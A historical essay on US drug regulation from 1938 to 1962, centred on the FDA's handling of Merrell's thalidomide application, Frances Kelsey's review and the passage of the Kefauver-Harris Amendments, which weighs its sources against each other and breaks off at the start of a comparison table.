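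Congress did provide for efficacy in the batch-certification laws for insulin, penicillin and later antibiotics such as chloramphenicol. Under these laws, a drug stayed off the market if the FDA did not act, whereas under the 1938 procedure it could go on sale. Smith noted that the law exempted the certified antibiotics from the new-drug section. Their makers filed petitions instead of NDAs, and Kelsey recalled that a separate Division of Antibiotics handled them under its own rules.

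Efficacy had a narrower meaning here than it would have in 1962. According to Lehnhard, the FDA tested each batch of insulin for identity, strength, quality and purity. A weak batch would not give a diabetic the expected effect, and one that was too strong could be dangerous. The tests protected patients against both, but did not check whether insulin itself treated diabetes, which is the kind of fact the 1962 standard required the maker of a new drug to prove. Certification still gave the FDA years of practice in judging drugs before sale, though only the drugs that Congress named.

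Within two months of the 1938 Act, the FDA had begun to identify medicines, including the sulfa drugs, that no label could make safe for patients to use on their own. Officials, drug makers and health practitioners then argued for years over which drugs should require a prescription. Congress settled the matter in 1951 with the Durham-Humphrey Amendment, which defined three groups of prescription drugs. Lehnhard lists these as certain habit-forming drugs; drugs that were unsafe for self-medication because of their toxicity, other potential for harm or method of use; and new drugs whose applications limited them to prescription sale. Pharmacists could no longer sell these drugs without a prescription, or refill a prescription without the prescriber's authorisation.

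The third group gave reviewers an option between blocking a drug and letting anyone buy it. They could allow an application to take effect on condition that patients got the drug through a doctor, who could then weigh its risks for each patient. Smith relied heavily on doctors to do this. He asked them to report any adverse reactions and to study the labelling, pointing out that careful labelling works "only if it is read".

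### Chloramphenicol

Parke, Davis and Company introduced the antibiotic chloramphenicol in 1949 as Chloromycetin. It was valuable against typhoid fever and other serious infections, but doctors also prescribed it widely for minor ones. In a small number of patients it caused aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, and many of them died. As reports of these cases accumulated, the FDA investigated in 1952 and consulted the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. The FDA decided to keep the drug on sale with a stronger warning on the label. Prescriptions fell sharply but recovered later in the decade.

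Congress did not respond to the chloramphenicol deaths with an approval law, which makes them a counterexample to the common view, reported by Carpenter and Sin, that drug disasters produce new regulatory statutes. The elixir had killed its victims within weeks, and its toxic solvent had no medical benefit, whereas the chloramphenicol deaths were scattered over several years and the drug was saving other patients' lives. Congress had also already been rewriting the drug law in 1937, so supporters of the new-drug clause had a bill to attach it to, and there was no comparable bill in 1952.

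An approval requirement would not have been an obvious remedy either. Chloramphenicol was already a certified drug, so the FDA had to pass every batch before sale, but a pure, full-strength batch could still cause aplastic anaemia. The reaction was also so rare that a trial of a few hundred patients would probably have missed it. Smith warned in 1956 that general use was usually a more severe test of a drug than the supervised studies before it, and could reveal unexpected effects. To find such effects, the FDA needed reports from doctors after a drug went on sale, but it still had no legal power to require them.

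## The thalidomide application, 1960 to 1962

Thalidomide, the drug most closely associated with the end of the 1938 procedure, never went on general sale in the United States. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it at home in 1957 as Contergan, a sleeping pill available without a prescription. Doctors liked it because an overdose seemed almost harmless, while an overdose of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, could kill. Women also took it for morning sickness. The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati held the American licence and planned to sell the drug as Kevadon.

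### The filing date and the first letter

Merrell's application reached Frances Kelsey in September 1960, about six weeks after she joined the FDA. It was the second she had received. Kelsey recalls that her supervisors chose it for her because she was new and they expected no problems with a sleeping pill. She suspected that Merrell also expected none because the drug had succeeded in Europe, and so had taken less care over the application.

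The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* and Warsh (2018) both date the filing to 12 September 1960. The 60s at 50, a blog that retells the news of the decade, dates it four days earlier in *Thursday, September 8, 1960* (2010). According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, the FDA sent its first letter calling the application incomplete on 10 November. The sixtieth day after 12 September was 11 November, so Kelsey's letter went out with one day left. If the sixty days had started on 8 September, they would have ended on 7 November, and Merrell could have started selling Kevadon three days before the FDA objected. Nobody claims that this happened, so 12 September is much more likely.

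The reviewers may have left such a narrow margin simply because they used the time they had, not because they nearly forgot. The FDA's reminder system ran to the fifty-ninth day. Scientific American also relays an account by Jennifer Vanderbes, who wrote a book on the case, that Barbara Moulton, a former FDA reviewer, told Kelsey about the incomplete letter as an option "that no one tells you about". Moulton may well have advised her friend, but reviewers had been sending such letters for years, so the option was not a secret.

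### What the three reviewers objected to

Press accounts gave most of the credit to Kelsey. *Morton Mintz, NF ’64* reprints the opening of Mintz's July 1962 Washington Post report, which attributed the outcome to one government physician's "skepticism and stubbornness". But the chemist Lee Geismar and the pharmacologist Jiro Oyama also found problems in the application, and either could have held it up alone.

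Geismar had trained in Germany and could read the German reports that Merrell had submitted. She found mistakes in the company's translations, though Kelsey did not know whether they mattered much. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, Geismar also noted omissions that made the drug's composition and strength difficult to determine. She still had questions when Joseph Murray, Merrell's representative, visited her on 6 January 1961.

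Oyama was concerned that animals absorbed thalidomide very poorly. The animal studies looked good on the whole because animals could swallow large doses without ill effects, but this was a weak guide to what would happen in a patient who absorbed more of the drug. Thalidomide also made people sleepy but did not put animals to sleep, which puzzled Kelsey, according to Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster*. This suggested that the drug might act differently in people in other ways too.

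Kelsey objected to the clinical evidence. She remembered about thirty doctors' reports, many of them "more testimonials than scientific studies", and thought they did not support Merrell's glowing claims. The FDA's historian John Swann says she also wanted data on long-term use because of how patients would take a sedative. Her husband Ellis, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, read part of the application. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* quotes him calling one section "an interesting collection of meaningless pseudoscientific jargon". He also noted Merrell's claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose, which he said could be made for no other substance.

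In November 1960 none of the reviewers had evidence that thalidomide was dangerous. To reject the application under section 505, they needed to show only that Merrell had not demonstrated that the drug was safe, although Scientific American states that Kelsey had to prove it unsafe.

### Resubmissions

Murray phoned within days of the first letter, and in mid-December he and a colleague brought new data to a meeting in Washington. Kelsey found the data unconvincing. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) quotes her memo of a telephone call later that month, in which Murray wanted an early conference because Merrell was "anxious to market Kevadon" and needed to brief its salesmen. In January he asked her superiors for a different reviewer, but they kept her on the case. Merrell had hoped to start selling the drug by Christmas, which it considered the best season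 for sedatives.

According to UChicago Medicine, Kelsey turned the application away four times for insufficient data. WETA says she asked for more data every sixty days, but four letters in about a year are too few for that schedule.

### The report of nerve damage

Kelsey first saw evidence of harm in a letter from Leslie Florence, a doctor in Scotland, in the British Medical Journal of 31 December 1960. Florence described four patients who had taken thalidomide every night for a long time. They had prickling or numbness that began in the feet and moved to the hands, along with cold extremities, leg cramps and poor muscle control. They improved markedly when he stopped the drug. These were symptoms of peripheral neuritis, damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, and in some thalidomide patients the damage was permanent. A postal strike delayed the journal, and Kelsey read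 the letter in late January or early February 1961.

If the application had taken effect on 11 November, Merrell could have been selling Kevadon for seven weeks by the time Florence's letter appeared. Stopping sales would have meant suspending the application, and Kelsey remembered that withdrawing one already in effect was "quite a tedious procedure". Because the application was still pending, she could ask Merrell for more evidence and wait.

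Murray telephoned several times that February without mentioning nerve damage. When Kelsey asked him about it on 23 February, he admitted that he had seen Florence's letter. He had written to Distillers, the British distributor, about it a week earlier. Distillers had heard of the problem from Florence himself in February 1959 and had put warnings on its labels by August 1960, before Merrell filed its application. How much Merrell knew is less clear. Kelsey says the FDA thoroughly investigated whether the company had been negligent and, as far as she could recall, could not establish that it had.

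Murray went to Europe and reported that the side effect was not very serious and might be due to poor diet. The FDA wanted documentation, and told Merrell to ask American doctors who had given patients the drug for long periods whether they had seen nerve damage. Several had. In April the company also argued that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates because people could not use it to kill themselves. Kelsey saw some truth in this, but did not think it outweighed the known danger or what nobody yet knew about the drug.

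In May 1961 Kelsey wrote to Murray that "the burden of proof that the drug is safe" lay with the applicant, and that he had apparently known of the nerve damage in England and had not "forthrightly disclosed" it. UChicago Medicine, which quotes the letter, dates it 5 May, while Kelsey's recollections give 25 May. Murray telephoned Smith, called the letter "somewhat libelous" and asked whether it could be reconsidered. Smith told him that the agency backed Kelsey.

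### The question about pregnancy

The nerve damage led the FDA to ask whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The agency's paediatricians were already working on guidance about drugs for infants. Chloramphenicol had proved especially toxic to very small babies, whose livers could not break it down, and hormones prescribed to prevent miscarriage had partly masculinised some baby girls. During the war, Kelsey had studied the effects of quinine on embryos. She reasoned that if thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves within a few months, it might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months.

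Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy, as a way to make women more comfortable. It was unwilling to run a longer study, but offered to state on the label that the drug's effects in pregnancy were unknown. In early September 1961 the company brought its clinical investigators to a conference with the FDA. Kelsey found such meetings an ordeal because the firm chose people who would support it. But the investigators stopped criticising the agency when the discussion turned to pregnancy and they realised that the data did not exist. Murray argued that any problem would already have appeared, since so many people had used the drug. Later that month he called again, hoping to print brochures in October for the Christmas season.

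The reviewers did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects. They suspected that it might harm a fetus, but Kelsey says they were not necessarily thinking of "absent arms or legs", and she describes their objections as theoretical. She had not heard what doctors abroad were finding. In West Germany, doctors were by then seeing many babies with phocomelia, in which hands or feet grow almost directly from the shoulders or hips. The condition normally affects fewer than one baby in 100,000. In September 1961, a doctor in Krefeld published a paper on 27 babies with severe malformations but could not identify the cause. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, was tracing other cases, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had begun to suspect thalidomide.

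Mistaken assumptions about other countries delayed the discovery that thalidomide caused birth defects. Merrell took the drug's long use in Europe as evidence that it was safe. H. Weicker, who was investigating the German cases, asked American medical centres whether they had seen an increase in babies with these defects. Only the centre in Cincinnati had. Weicker believed that thalidomide was already on sale across the United States, so he took the absence of cases elsewhere as evidence that the drug was not to blame. FDA records later showed that one of Merrell's clinical investigators had delivered deformed babies.

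### The German withdrawal and the end of the application

On 29 November 1961, Grünenthal told Merrell that it was taking the drug off the German market because of reports linking it to birth defects. Murray told Kelsey the next day, and she was "very surprised". Merrell paused its American trials until it had more information and, on 5 December, wrote to warn the doctors named in its application, but it did not formally withdraw the application until 8 March 1962. Kelsey knew of nothing to suggest that the FDA had asked it to withdraw, and recalled that the company wanted to continue a few studies in which it saw no hazard, including one on cancer.

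The FDA never had to issue an order refusing thalidomide, although accounts of the case often say that the agency rejected it. It kept Kevadon off the market for almost sixteen months after the original deadline by finding the application incomplete, until Merrell gave up. The power to refuse still mattered, because Merrell could gain little by forcing a decision from reviewers who had grounds to refuse.

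### How thalidomide reached American patients

While the application was pending, Merrell distributed thalidomide to doctors across the country under the investigational exemption. Kelsey had asked for a list of investigators and received the names of thirty or forty doctors who had worked with the drug for some time and whose findings Merrell had used in its application. The company had also supplied a much larger group of doctors to prepare for the launch.

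The FDA later obtained Merrell's instructions to its salesmen, which told them to say to doctors that the drug was almost ready for the market and that doctors need not bother much about keeping records. Those instructions are hard to reconcile with the Act's condition that the drug be "intended solely for investigational use". HuffPost's *When Mad Men Met a Sedative* reports that doctors gave patients the tablets on routine visits, in containers with only directions for use, without telling them they were part of a study. According to EBSCO, Merrell had not tested the drug on pregnant animals, but implied to the doctors in its trials that pregnant women could take it safely.

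A guest on The Diane Rehm Show's *Thalidomide and FDA* (2010) similarly said that doctors tried the pills on patients without controls and asked how they felt. Such trials produced little useful evidence and left the FDA without a reliable record of who had taken the drug.

The FDA's own request did not expose the problem. When it asked Merrell to question doctors about nerve damage, it limited the inquiry to those whose patients had taken thalidomide for about four months or more. Kelsey thought this wording gave the company an excuse to leave out the rest. Not knowing about those other doctors, she believed in December 1961 that Merrell had warned everyone who had the drug. It had written to 37 of more than 1,200 doctors, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* In February 1962, Time's *Sleeping Pill Nightmare* reported that American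 consumption had presumably been small.

Officials became suspicious in March, when Merrell's withdrawal letter mentioned a later warning to all doctors who had received the drug. On 6 April, Kelsey and her colleague John Nestor visited Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had just spent six weeks investigating the German cases. Taussig showed them photographs and case histories that convinced them thalidomide was responsible. She had not known that American doctors were testing the drug. On 11 April the FDA asked Merrell for a complete list of recipients, and on 25 April it received more than 1,000 names.

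Recovering the tablets took months. On 20 July, nearly three months after it supplied the list, Merrell told FDA Commissioner George Larrick that it had completed a recall. FDA inspectors also had to visit the doctors, collect any remaining tablets and ask about pregnant patients. Scientific American says the government issued no public warning until after the press reports of July 1962. On 27 July, Kelsey still believed only several hundred Americans had taken the drug, according to Realtime1960s' *Dr. Kelsey Says Several Hundred Americans Took Thalidomide*.

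### The number of people exposed and injured

The count of doctors rose as officials and the company checked it. The FDA announced 1,229 on 30 July, according to Realtime1960s' *Senate Hearing on Thalidomide Called by Sen. Humphrey*, and Time reported 1,231 in August, up from an earlier estimate of about 100. Later accounts, including UChicago Medicine's, give 1,267. The book *Suffer the Children*, quoted by HuffPost, puts the number of tablets at 2,528,412, or about 2,000 per doctor.

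Most sources put the number of patients at nearly 20,000, but Swann gives a range of 15,000 to 20,000 and WETA says more than 20,000. These are all estimates because the records were so poor. HeinOnline's *The Thalidomide Tragedy* (2026) cites a congressional hearing for the estimate that over 3,700 of the patients were women of childbearing age. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* says that at least 207 patients were pregnant, while Swann says over 600. These figures do not strictly conflict, since 207 is a minimum, but neither source explains the gap.

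The FDA counted 17 babies with thalidomide injuries in the United States. Kelsey and Swann attribute about ten of these to tablets from Merrell's trials and about seven to tablets brought from abroad. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia attributes all 17 to women in the trials, but Kelsey's breakdown is more credible because she worked at the agency that investigated the cases. In 1962, for example, Sherri Chessen, a children's television presenter in Arizona, took Distaval, the British brand, which her husband had brought back from a trip. She learned that it was thalidomide only after reading about the drug that July. She had an abortion in Sweden, so the count of affected births would not include her case.

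The count of seventeen is probably too low. The FDA relied on birth statistics and on reports from doctors whom Merrell had told not to worry about records, some of whom had passed tablets to other doctors. A count of births also leaves out miscarriages. US Thalidomide, an organisation of American survivors, disputes the FDA's early statement that no woman who took the trial drug had so far given birth to an injured baby. By 13 September, according to Realtime1960s' *FDA Says Some U.S. Mothers Took Thalidomide*, the agency itself had reports of at least ten injured babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. None of these sources gives a firm basis for a higher total.

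### What the 1938 law prevented

Canada gives a rough idea of what might have happened if Merrell had been free to sell Kevadon in the United States. The company's Canadian subsidiary began selling it by prescription in April 1961 and withdrew it in March 1962 at the request of Canadian officials. Time reported at least 56 affected babies there by August 1962. The United States had about ten times as many people, so a similar rate would have meant more than 500 affected babies. American sales would also have started about five months earlier than in Canada if the application had taken effect in November 1960. UChicago Medicine estimates that around 8,000 children were affected worldwide.

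The power to refuse an application therefore prevented a much larger disaster, but the law did not guarantee that result. Taussig warned that thalidomide could have passed the existing drug laws, and wanted companies to test drugs on pregnant animals, which section 505 did not specifically require. If Merrell had submitted sound clinical studies and complete chemistry in September 1960, the deadline would have passed before the reviewers heard about the nerve damage, and they might have found no reason to object. Still, all three reviewers found real faults in the application, and their superiors supported them despite pressure from the company, so Senator Hubert Humphrey gave them too little credit when he said that only chance had blocked the drug.

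An approval requirement would not have changed the outcome for Kevadon, because the FDA objected before the application could take effect. Canada's licence for the drug did not protect patients there.

Control of testing failed. The FDA could keep Kevadon out of pharmacies, but Merrell still supplied it to more than 1,200 doctors. If the law had required the company to report its trials, name every doctor and keep records, the FDA could have questioned the scale of the distribution and warned the recipients in December 1961. Stricter rules on trials later addressed this failure directly.

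A requirement to prove efficacy would not by itself have protected against thalidomide's harms. The drug worked as a sedative, and a study of how well adults slept would not have revealed its effects on a fetus unless it included women in early pregnancy and followed their babies. An efficacy rule might have helped indirectly by forcing Merrell to run better trials, and Kelsey did complain that the studies failed to support the company's claims. But the FDA held up the application under a law that required only safety. Requiring proof of efficacy before sale also would not have stopped Merrell from supplying tablets under the investigational exemption. Such a rule could even expose more people to an unapproved drug, because proving that a drug works may require larger trials.

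## How the drug bill passed Congress, 1959 to 1962

The law that ended automatic effectiveness grew out of an inquiry into prices by the Senate's Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly, chaired by Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat. His staff began studying prescription drugs early in 1959, and the subcommittee held its first drug hearing on 7 December, nine months before Merrell applied to sell thalidomide.

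### From prices to efficacy

The hearings revealed prices that bore little relation to production costs. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) reports that Upjohn sold Orinase, a diabetes drug, for 14 cents a tablet when each cost one cent to make. The company's president testified that it had set the price "on the basis of competition", which for Orinase meant insulin. Sixteen tablets of a broad-spectrum antibiotic cost $5.10 for almost ten years, and several manufacturers charged the same. Kefauver found that Americans paid 1.8 to 3 times as much for drugs as people abroad. He blamed American patent law, which protected the molecule, while many other countries protected only the process for making it.

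Patients also could not shop around for prescription drugs. Kefauver said in a Senate debate (Congressional Record, 1962), "he who orders does not buy and he who buys does not order." By 1959, 44 states required pharmacists to dispense the exact brand the doctor prescribed. Firms therefore competed more for doctors' attention than on price, and they spent $750 million on advertising that year.

The inquiry took up efficacy because of patents and advertising. A firm could get a new patent by slightly altering an old drug or combining two, then promote the result to doctors as an advance. To judge whether patients were getting anything for the extra money, the subcommittee had to ask whether the new product worked. FDA historian John Swann recalls a former drug company executive who criticised the industry's advertising and added that, worse still, some of the products "just don't work". One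 advertisement for nitroglycerin cited a favourable medical journal article, but it was about a different dosage form from the one on sale.

Senator Alexander Wiley, a Wisconsin Republican on the subcommittee, rejected the criticism of prices, arguing that a "reasonable" price had no legal meaning and that the risks of drug discovery justified the profits. He had a point about Orinase, because the cost of making a tablet excludes the cost of research, including research on drugs that fail. His argument did not address the complaint that some products were useless.

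### The department's proposals of 1960

The FDA's parent department, Health, Education, and Welfare, was also considering changes to the drug law. *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), a National Library of Medicine interview with the lawyer who drafted most of the department's food and drug bills, describes this work. In June 1960 Secretary Arthur Flemming and FDA Commissioner George Larrick testified before Kefauver's subcommittee, and Larrick called for a requirement that new drugs be effective. On 1 July Flemming sent Congress a draft bill that would have widened factory inspections, required firms to record and report adverse reactions, let the FDA act against drugs made under inadequate controls, and extended batch testing to all antibiotics.

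The draft did not require proof of efficacy. Ellenbogen explained that such a requirement raised policy questions so important that the Budget Bureau, which cleared departments' proposals to Congress, would have wanted to consult the Commerce Department and others first. Flemming expected to decide on the matter within a few days.

Richard McFadyen, the historian who conducted the interview, thought that Kefauver's hearings had prompted the department to act. Ellenbogen insisted that the department would have made these proposals anyway and that Kefauver had taken them over. But in a 1960 memorandum Ellenbogen had described the July draft as a "crash" effort, and Kefauver had introduced a first drug bill on 15 June. The department probably supplied most of the ideas on safety and efficacy, and Kefauver probably pushed it to act quickly. Although Ellenbogen had reason to defend his department's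 record, he credited Kefauver with the proposals on drug names and on licensing manufacturers.

### S. 1552 and its opponents

Kefauver introduced S. 1552 on 12 April 1961. Three of its clauses were about patents and competition:

- After three years, the holder of a drug patent would have had to license it to any qualified firm for a royalty of 8 per cent.
- A modified drug or a combination of drugs could have received a patent only if the Secretary found that it had significantly greater therapeutic value than the original.
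- Companies would have had to file their agreements about drug patents with the government.

Wilkening describes the second clause as a condition for selling a drug. Ellenbogen, who analysed the clause for the department, treated it as a condition for a patent, so a firm could still have sold a drug that was no better than rival drugs.

The rest of the bill amended the food and drug law. It would have required makers of prescription drugs to hold a federal licence, to prove that new drugs worked, and to show a simple official (or "generic") name alongside the brand name on labels and in advertisements. Bills amending that law normally went to a different Senate committee. According to Ellenbogen, Kefauver's subcommittee had a claim to this one only because of the clause on patent agreements, which amended an antitrust law, and Kefauver put that clause first.

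Abraham Ribicoff, Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare under President Kennedy, supported the food and drug clauses. He pointed out that makers of drugs for hogs and other animals had been required since 1913 to show that their products worked, but makers of prescription drugs for people had not. He took no official position on the patent clauses. Ellenbogen thought the department's written report on the bill amounted to "yes, but no".

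The department had practical doubts about licensing. Its food and drug lawyer, William Goodrich, argued that revoking a licence was too drastic a penalty to use. He recalled that a licensed maker of animal medicines had concealed the deaths of two hogs during its research, and officials had not felt able to put the company out of business over it.

Drug makers fought the bill mainly over patents. William Graham, chairman of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, said the bill challenged "the very existence of our industry in its present form". The industry argued that developing the modified steroids prednisolone and dexamethasone would not have been worthwhile for firms under Kefauver's patent rules. It ran advertisements in *Reader's Digest* and other magazines contrasting American and Soviet drug research. Parke-Davis asked its employees and stockholders to write to Congress, and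 a Michigan senator received many nearly identical letters.

The industry made concessions on the rest of the bill. Kefauver told the Senate that drug makers had opposed every change during his first hearings but accepted about three-quarters of the provisions when they returned to testify on the bill. He did not list the ones they accepted.

By Kefauver's account, representatives of the American Medical Association (AMA) found nothing in the bill they could support. They objected to efficacy review because they believed only practising doctors could decide whether a drug worked. One AMA member told the hearings that the only possible final test was extensive use by large numbers of doctors.

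This argument had some merit, because patients in ordinary practice are more varied than patients in a trial. But a doctor who sees a patient recover cannot easily tell whether the drug helped or the illness passed on its own, and many doctors were learning about new drugs from the advertisements that Kefauver had criticised. The AMA also had a financial interest, since drug advertising in its journal had become one of its main sources of income. The *New England Journal of Medicine* disagreed with the AMA about efficacy review. Its 1961 editorials supported most of the bill but questioned the patent clauses.

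### The committee's compromise

On 8 March 1962 the subcommittee approved a revised bill by five votes to three, along party lines. It then went to the full Judiciary Committee, chaired by Senator James Eastland of Mississippi. Kennedy wrote to Eastland on 10 April in support of S. 1552. He asked for several additions, including a power to withdraw a drug's approval if there was "substantial doubt" about its efficacy or safety. He hoped that disagreement over compulsory patent licences would not delay the rest of the bill. He did not mention the 60-day rule.

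The administration had no drug bill of its own in the Senate because Kefauver, in Ellenbogen's words, had been "moving heaven and earth" to prevent one. The department sent its version to the House, where Oren Harris of Arkansas introduced it in May.

A drug scandal that spring could have helped Kefauver. Merrell made MER/29 (triparanol), a cholesterol drug whose application had taken effect in 1960. Several hundred thousand Americans took it, and some developed cataracts, lost their hair or had severe skin reactions. A tip led to a former laboratory worker, and in April 1962 FDA inspectors found that Merrell had falsified animal test results. The company withdrew the drug that month and later pleaded no contest to criminal charges.

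MER/29 was a clearer failure of the 1938 procedure than thalidomide, because the FDA had let the application take effect. An approval requirement would not have fixed the underlying problem, since reviewers would have been reading the same false data. The scandal put pressure on Congress to strengthen inspections and record-keeping, but it did not save Kefauver's bill from the committee.

Eastland called private meetings to work out a compromise. Department officials asked him to invite Kefauver, but he refused or neglected to. When the committee presented Kefauver with the compromise in June, he went to the Senate floor and attacked it.

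The committee dropped all three patent clauses from the version it reported on 19 July. Eastland later explained that compulsory licences would have reduced the incentive to take risks in research, that the new test for patents raised too many technical questions, and that any rule on patent agreements should cover every industry. The committee also replaced the licence for drug makers with annual registration, which Ellenbogen believed the industry had proposed. As the bill headed to the Senate floor, The Nation's *Watering the Drug Bill* (1962) called it a shadow of what Kefauver had wanted.

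| | Kefauver's bill, April 1961 | Committee bill, July 1962 | Law, October 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic effectiveness | Not among the main changes that Wilkening lists; makers would have needed a licence | Probably kept, judging by Eastland's account; registration replaced the licence | Ended: no new drug could go on sale without FDA approval |
| Efficacy | Makers had to prove that a new drug worked | Kept in some form | Makers had to supply substantial evidence |
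| Trials | More FDA control over the testing of new drugs | FDA could require records and reports | FDA could also require animal tests before human trials; new rules on patients' consent |
| Patents and prices | Compulsory licences after three years; limits on patents for modified drugs | No patent limits; the department would advise the Patent Office | No patent limits and no price controls |

Most of the final law's provisions had been proposed before the thalidomide publicity. Larrick had proposed efficacy review before Merrell filed its thalidomide application, and Flemming's 1960 draft already included inspections, manufacturing controls, reports of adverse reactions and batch testing of antibiotics. The rules on drug names and advertising came from Kefauver's bill. Eastland said the July 1962 text met every request in Kennedy's April letter except one, on barbiturates and amphetamines.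 Since Kennedy had asked for power to withdraw drugs of doubtful efficacy, the committee must have kept some test of efficacy.

The provision ending automatic effectiveness is harder to date. In the Congressional Record, Eastland described it as a feature of the bill "in the context of the August 20 amendments", which suggests, but does not prove, that the July version lacked it. The requirement for animal tests was clearly added later, in response to thalidomide.

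### From the Washington Post report to the signing

Helen Taussig had told Congress about the birth defects in the spring, but the press gave them little attention. Kefauver's staff knew that Frances Kelsey had held up the American application, and they passed the story to the Washington Post, which published Morton Mintz's report on its front page on 15 July. The committee still reported its weakened bill four days later, and the story affected Congress only as it spread.

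At a press conference in August, Kennedy warned Americans that they might have thalidomide in their medicine cabinets. He also wrote to Eastland again on 3 August. *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Kennedy, 1962) enclosed amendments he called "essential to strengthen S. 1552". The committee began meeting to discuss the amendments on 6 August and unanimously approved a new text on 20 August. This time Kefauver's side took part, and his economist John Blair did most of the negotiating for it.

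The new text barred a drug from sale until the FDA had approved it. The agency would have 180 days to approve an application or offer the maker a hearing. Kefauver defended the change by saying some harmful drugs had reached the market because the FDA ran out of time to study them. Kelsey recalled only one missed deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Kefauver's claim unless he meant that reviewers had read applications in a hurry and let them through.

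The committee also worried that the FDA might be too strict. Eastland said that most experts had often been wrong when they first condemned a new drug. The bill therefore required substantial evidence that a drug worked rather than general agreement among doctors.

The Senate debated the bill on 23 August. Kefauver called it a good measure, although weaker in some respects than he wanted. He proposed letting the FDA require animal tests before a drug went to people, arguing that tests on rabbits would have revealed thalidomide's effects. He also tried to bring back compulsory patent licences, but only for drugs that sold for more than five times the cost of production and research. The Senate rejected the patent proposal and passed the bill that day by 78 votes to none.

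The House passed its own version on 27 September, and negotiators from the two chambers settled the differences. The Senate accepted the final text on 3 October. The House followed on 4 October by 347 votes to none, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*. FDA's anniversary article *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* gives 2 October for both chambers, but the House roll call contradicts this. Kennedy signed the bill on 10 October, 87 days after the Post report, and handed Kefauver a pen while Kelsey looked on.

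The inquiry had begun with drug prices, but the law did nothing directly to lower them. Time's *Medicine* (1962) predicted that the law might even raise some prices by a few cents, because firms would have to keep more records.

### Why Congress acted

Time's explanation was the national shock over thalidomide, and the sequence of events supports it. The committee was weakening the bill in June, but by late August no senator would vote against a stronger one. The explanation would be weaker if similar shocks had regularly failed to produce laws, and there are two such cases. The chloramphenicol deaths of the early 1950s led to a warning label rather than a law, and MER/29 did not stop the committee's compromise two months later.

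Thalidomide differed from both in ways that mattered politically. The photographs of injured babies were easy to understand, the story had a heroine inside the government, and Kefauver's staff released it when they had a bill to promote. But the shock does not explain why Congress responded with a rule on efficacy, since the problem with thalidomide was safety.

The bill's history explains why the 1962 law included the efficacy rule. After three years of hearings, Congress had a text it could pass before public attention moved on. Legislators did not write most of the law from scratch after July, which would have ruled out this explanation. The explanation is weaker for affirmative approval, which may have entered the bill only in August. It also cannot explain why the law passed when it did, because S. 1552 had already been before the Senate for 15 months when the Post published its report.

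Daniel Carpenter gives more weight to the FDA itself. He argues that the agency's reputation gave authority to ideas about testing and efficacy that its officials had developed well before 1962. Flemming's draft, Larrick's testimony and Ellenbogen's account of how much of the legislation the department wrote all support him. The thalidomide file was also valuable evidence that FDA reviewers could spot a weak application.

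Carpenter's explanation would be weaker if the agency had opposed the main changes or if Congress had distrusted it. The department hesitated over efficacy in 1960 and was unenthusiastic about several of Kefauver's ideas. The FDA's reputation also suffered that year, when Kefauver's hearings revealed that Henry Welch, the head of its antibiotics division, had received about $280,000 from a magazine he half owned. Much of the magazine's income came from reprints sold to the companies he regulated. Welch resigned, and a grand jury was still investigating in August 1962. The agency's expertise shaped the bill throughout, but its public reputation probably helped most after newspapers had made Kelsey famous.

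The law may also have passed because drug makers could accept it. The patent clauses, which they had fought hardest, were gone by July. Time judged that the new law would make little difference to the leading companies, whose standards were already high, while weaker competitors would have to spend more. Kefauver credited the industry with helping to improve the bill in August.

If the industry's acceptance had been enough, however, the bill should have passed sooner, because by Kefauver's account drug makers had accepted most of it before the hearings ended in February 1962. The August text also went further than the committee's June compromise. A public campaign by the industry against that text would have shown how much its consent mattered, but few companies would have wanted to start one while thalidomide was in the news. The AMA's defeat is better evidence of how much opposition mattered,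 because it opposed the whole bill. The industry's influence is clearest in what the law left out, above all any control over patents or prices.

These explanations are largely compatible. Thalidomide gave Congress a reason to act in 1962, and the existing bill and the department's drafts largely determined what Congress enacted. By then, the industry had removed the clauses that threatened it most.

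### What might have passed without thalidomide

McFadyen wrote in his introduction to the National Library of Medicine interview that Congress would probably have passed no law without thalidomide. Ascik (1978) says without qualification in *The Drug Regulation Act*, a report for the Heritage Foundation, that the amendments would not have been enacted. Both are probably right about 1962, because Kefauver was at odds with the committee and Harris was still holding hearings in the House in late August, near the end of the session.

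The drug law would probably not have stayed as it was for long. The department had wanted changes since 1960, under both Eisenhower and Kennedy, and the committee's July text shows what senators, officials and drug makers could agree on before the publicity took hold. A later bill would probably have included registration, stronger inspections, reports of adverse reactions and some test of efficacy. It would almost certainly have left patents alone. Kefauver died in August 1963, so any later effort to control prices would have lacked its leading advocate.

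The FDA could tighten the rules on drug trials without Congress. Eastland noted that the agency could already attach conditions to the investigational exemption, including requirements for records and reports, and that it had recently issued new regulations. MER/29 alone might have led the agency to tighten the rules.

Affirmative approval is the provision least likely to have passed without thalidomide. FDA reviewers could already send letters declaring an application incomplete, so they needed better data more than they needed a new default. Kennedy's April letter did not ask for affirmative approval. Without thalidomide, Congress might well have required proof of efficacy and still let an application take effect when the FDA missed its deadline.

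## What the 1962 Amendments changed

*50 Years*, Clarke's anniversary article for the FDA, calls the 1962 law "a revolution in FDA regulatory authority". The law reversed the default for selling a new drug, added a test of efficacy, and gave the government control over trials on people. Accounts often treat these three changes as one, but Congress could have made any of them without the other two. They appear in separate sections of the *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962). Section 104, on approval, and section 102, on efficacy, applied to new applications from 10 October 1962, the day Kennedy signed the law. Section 103, on trials and on reports after sale, took effect on 1 May 1963.

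| | 1938 Act | 1962 Amendments |
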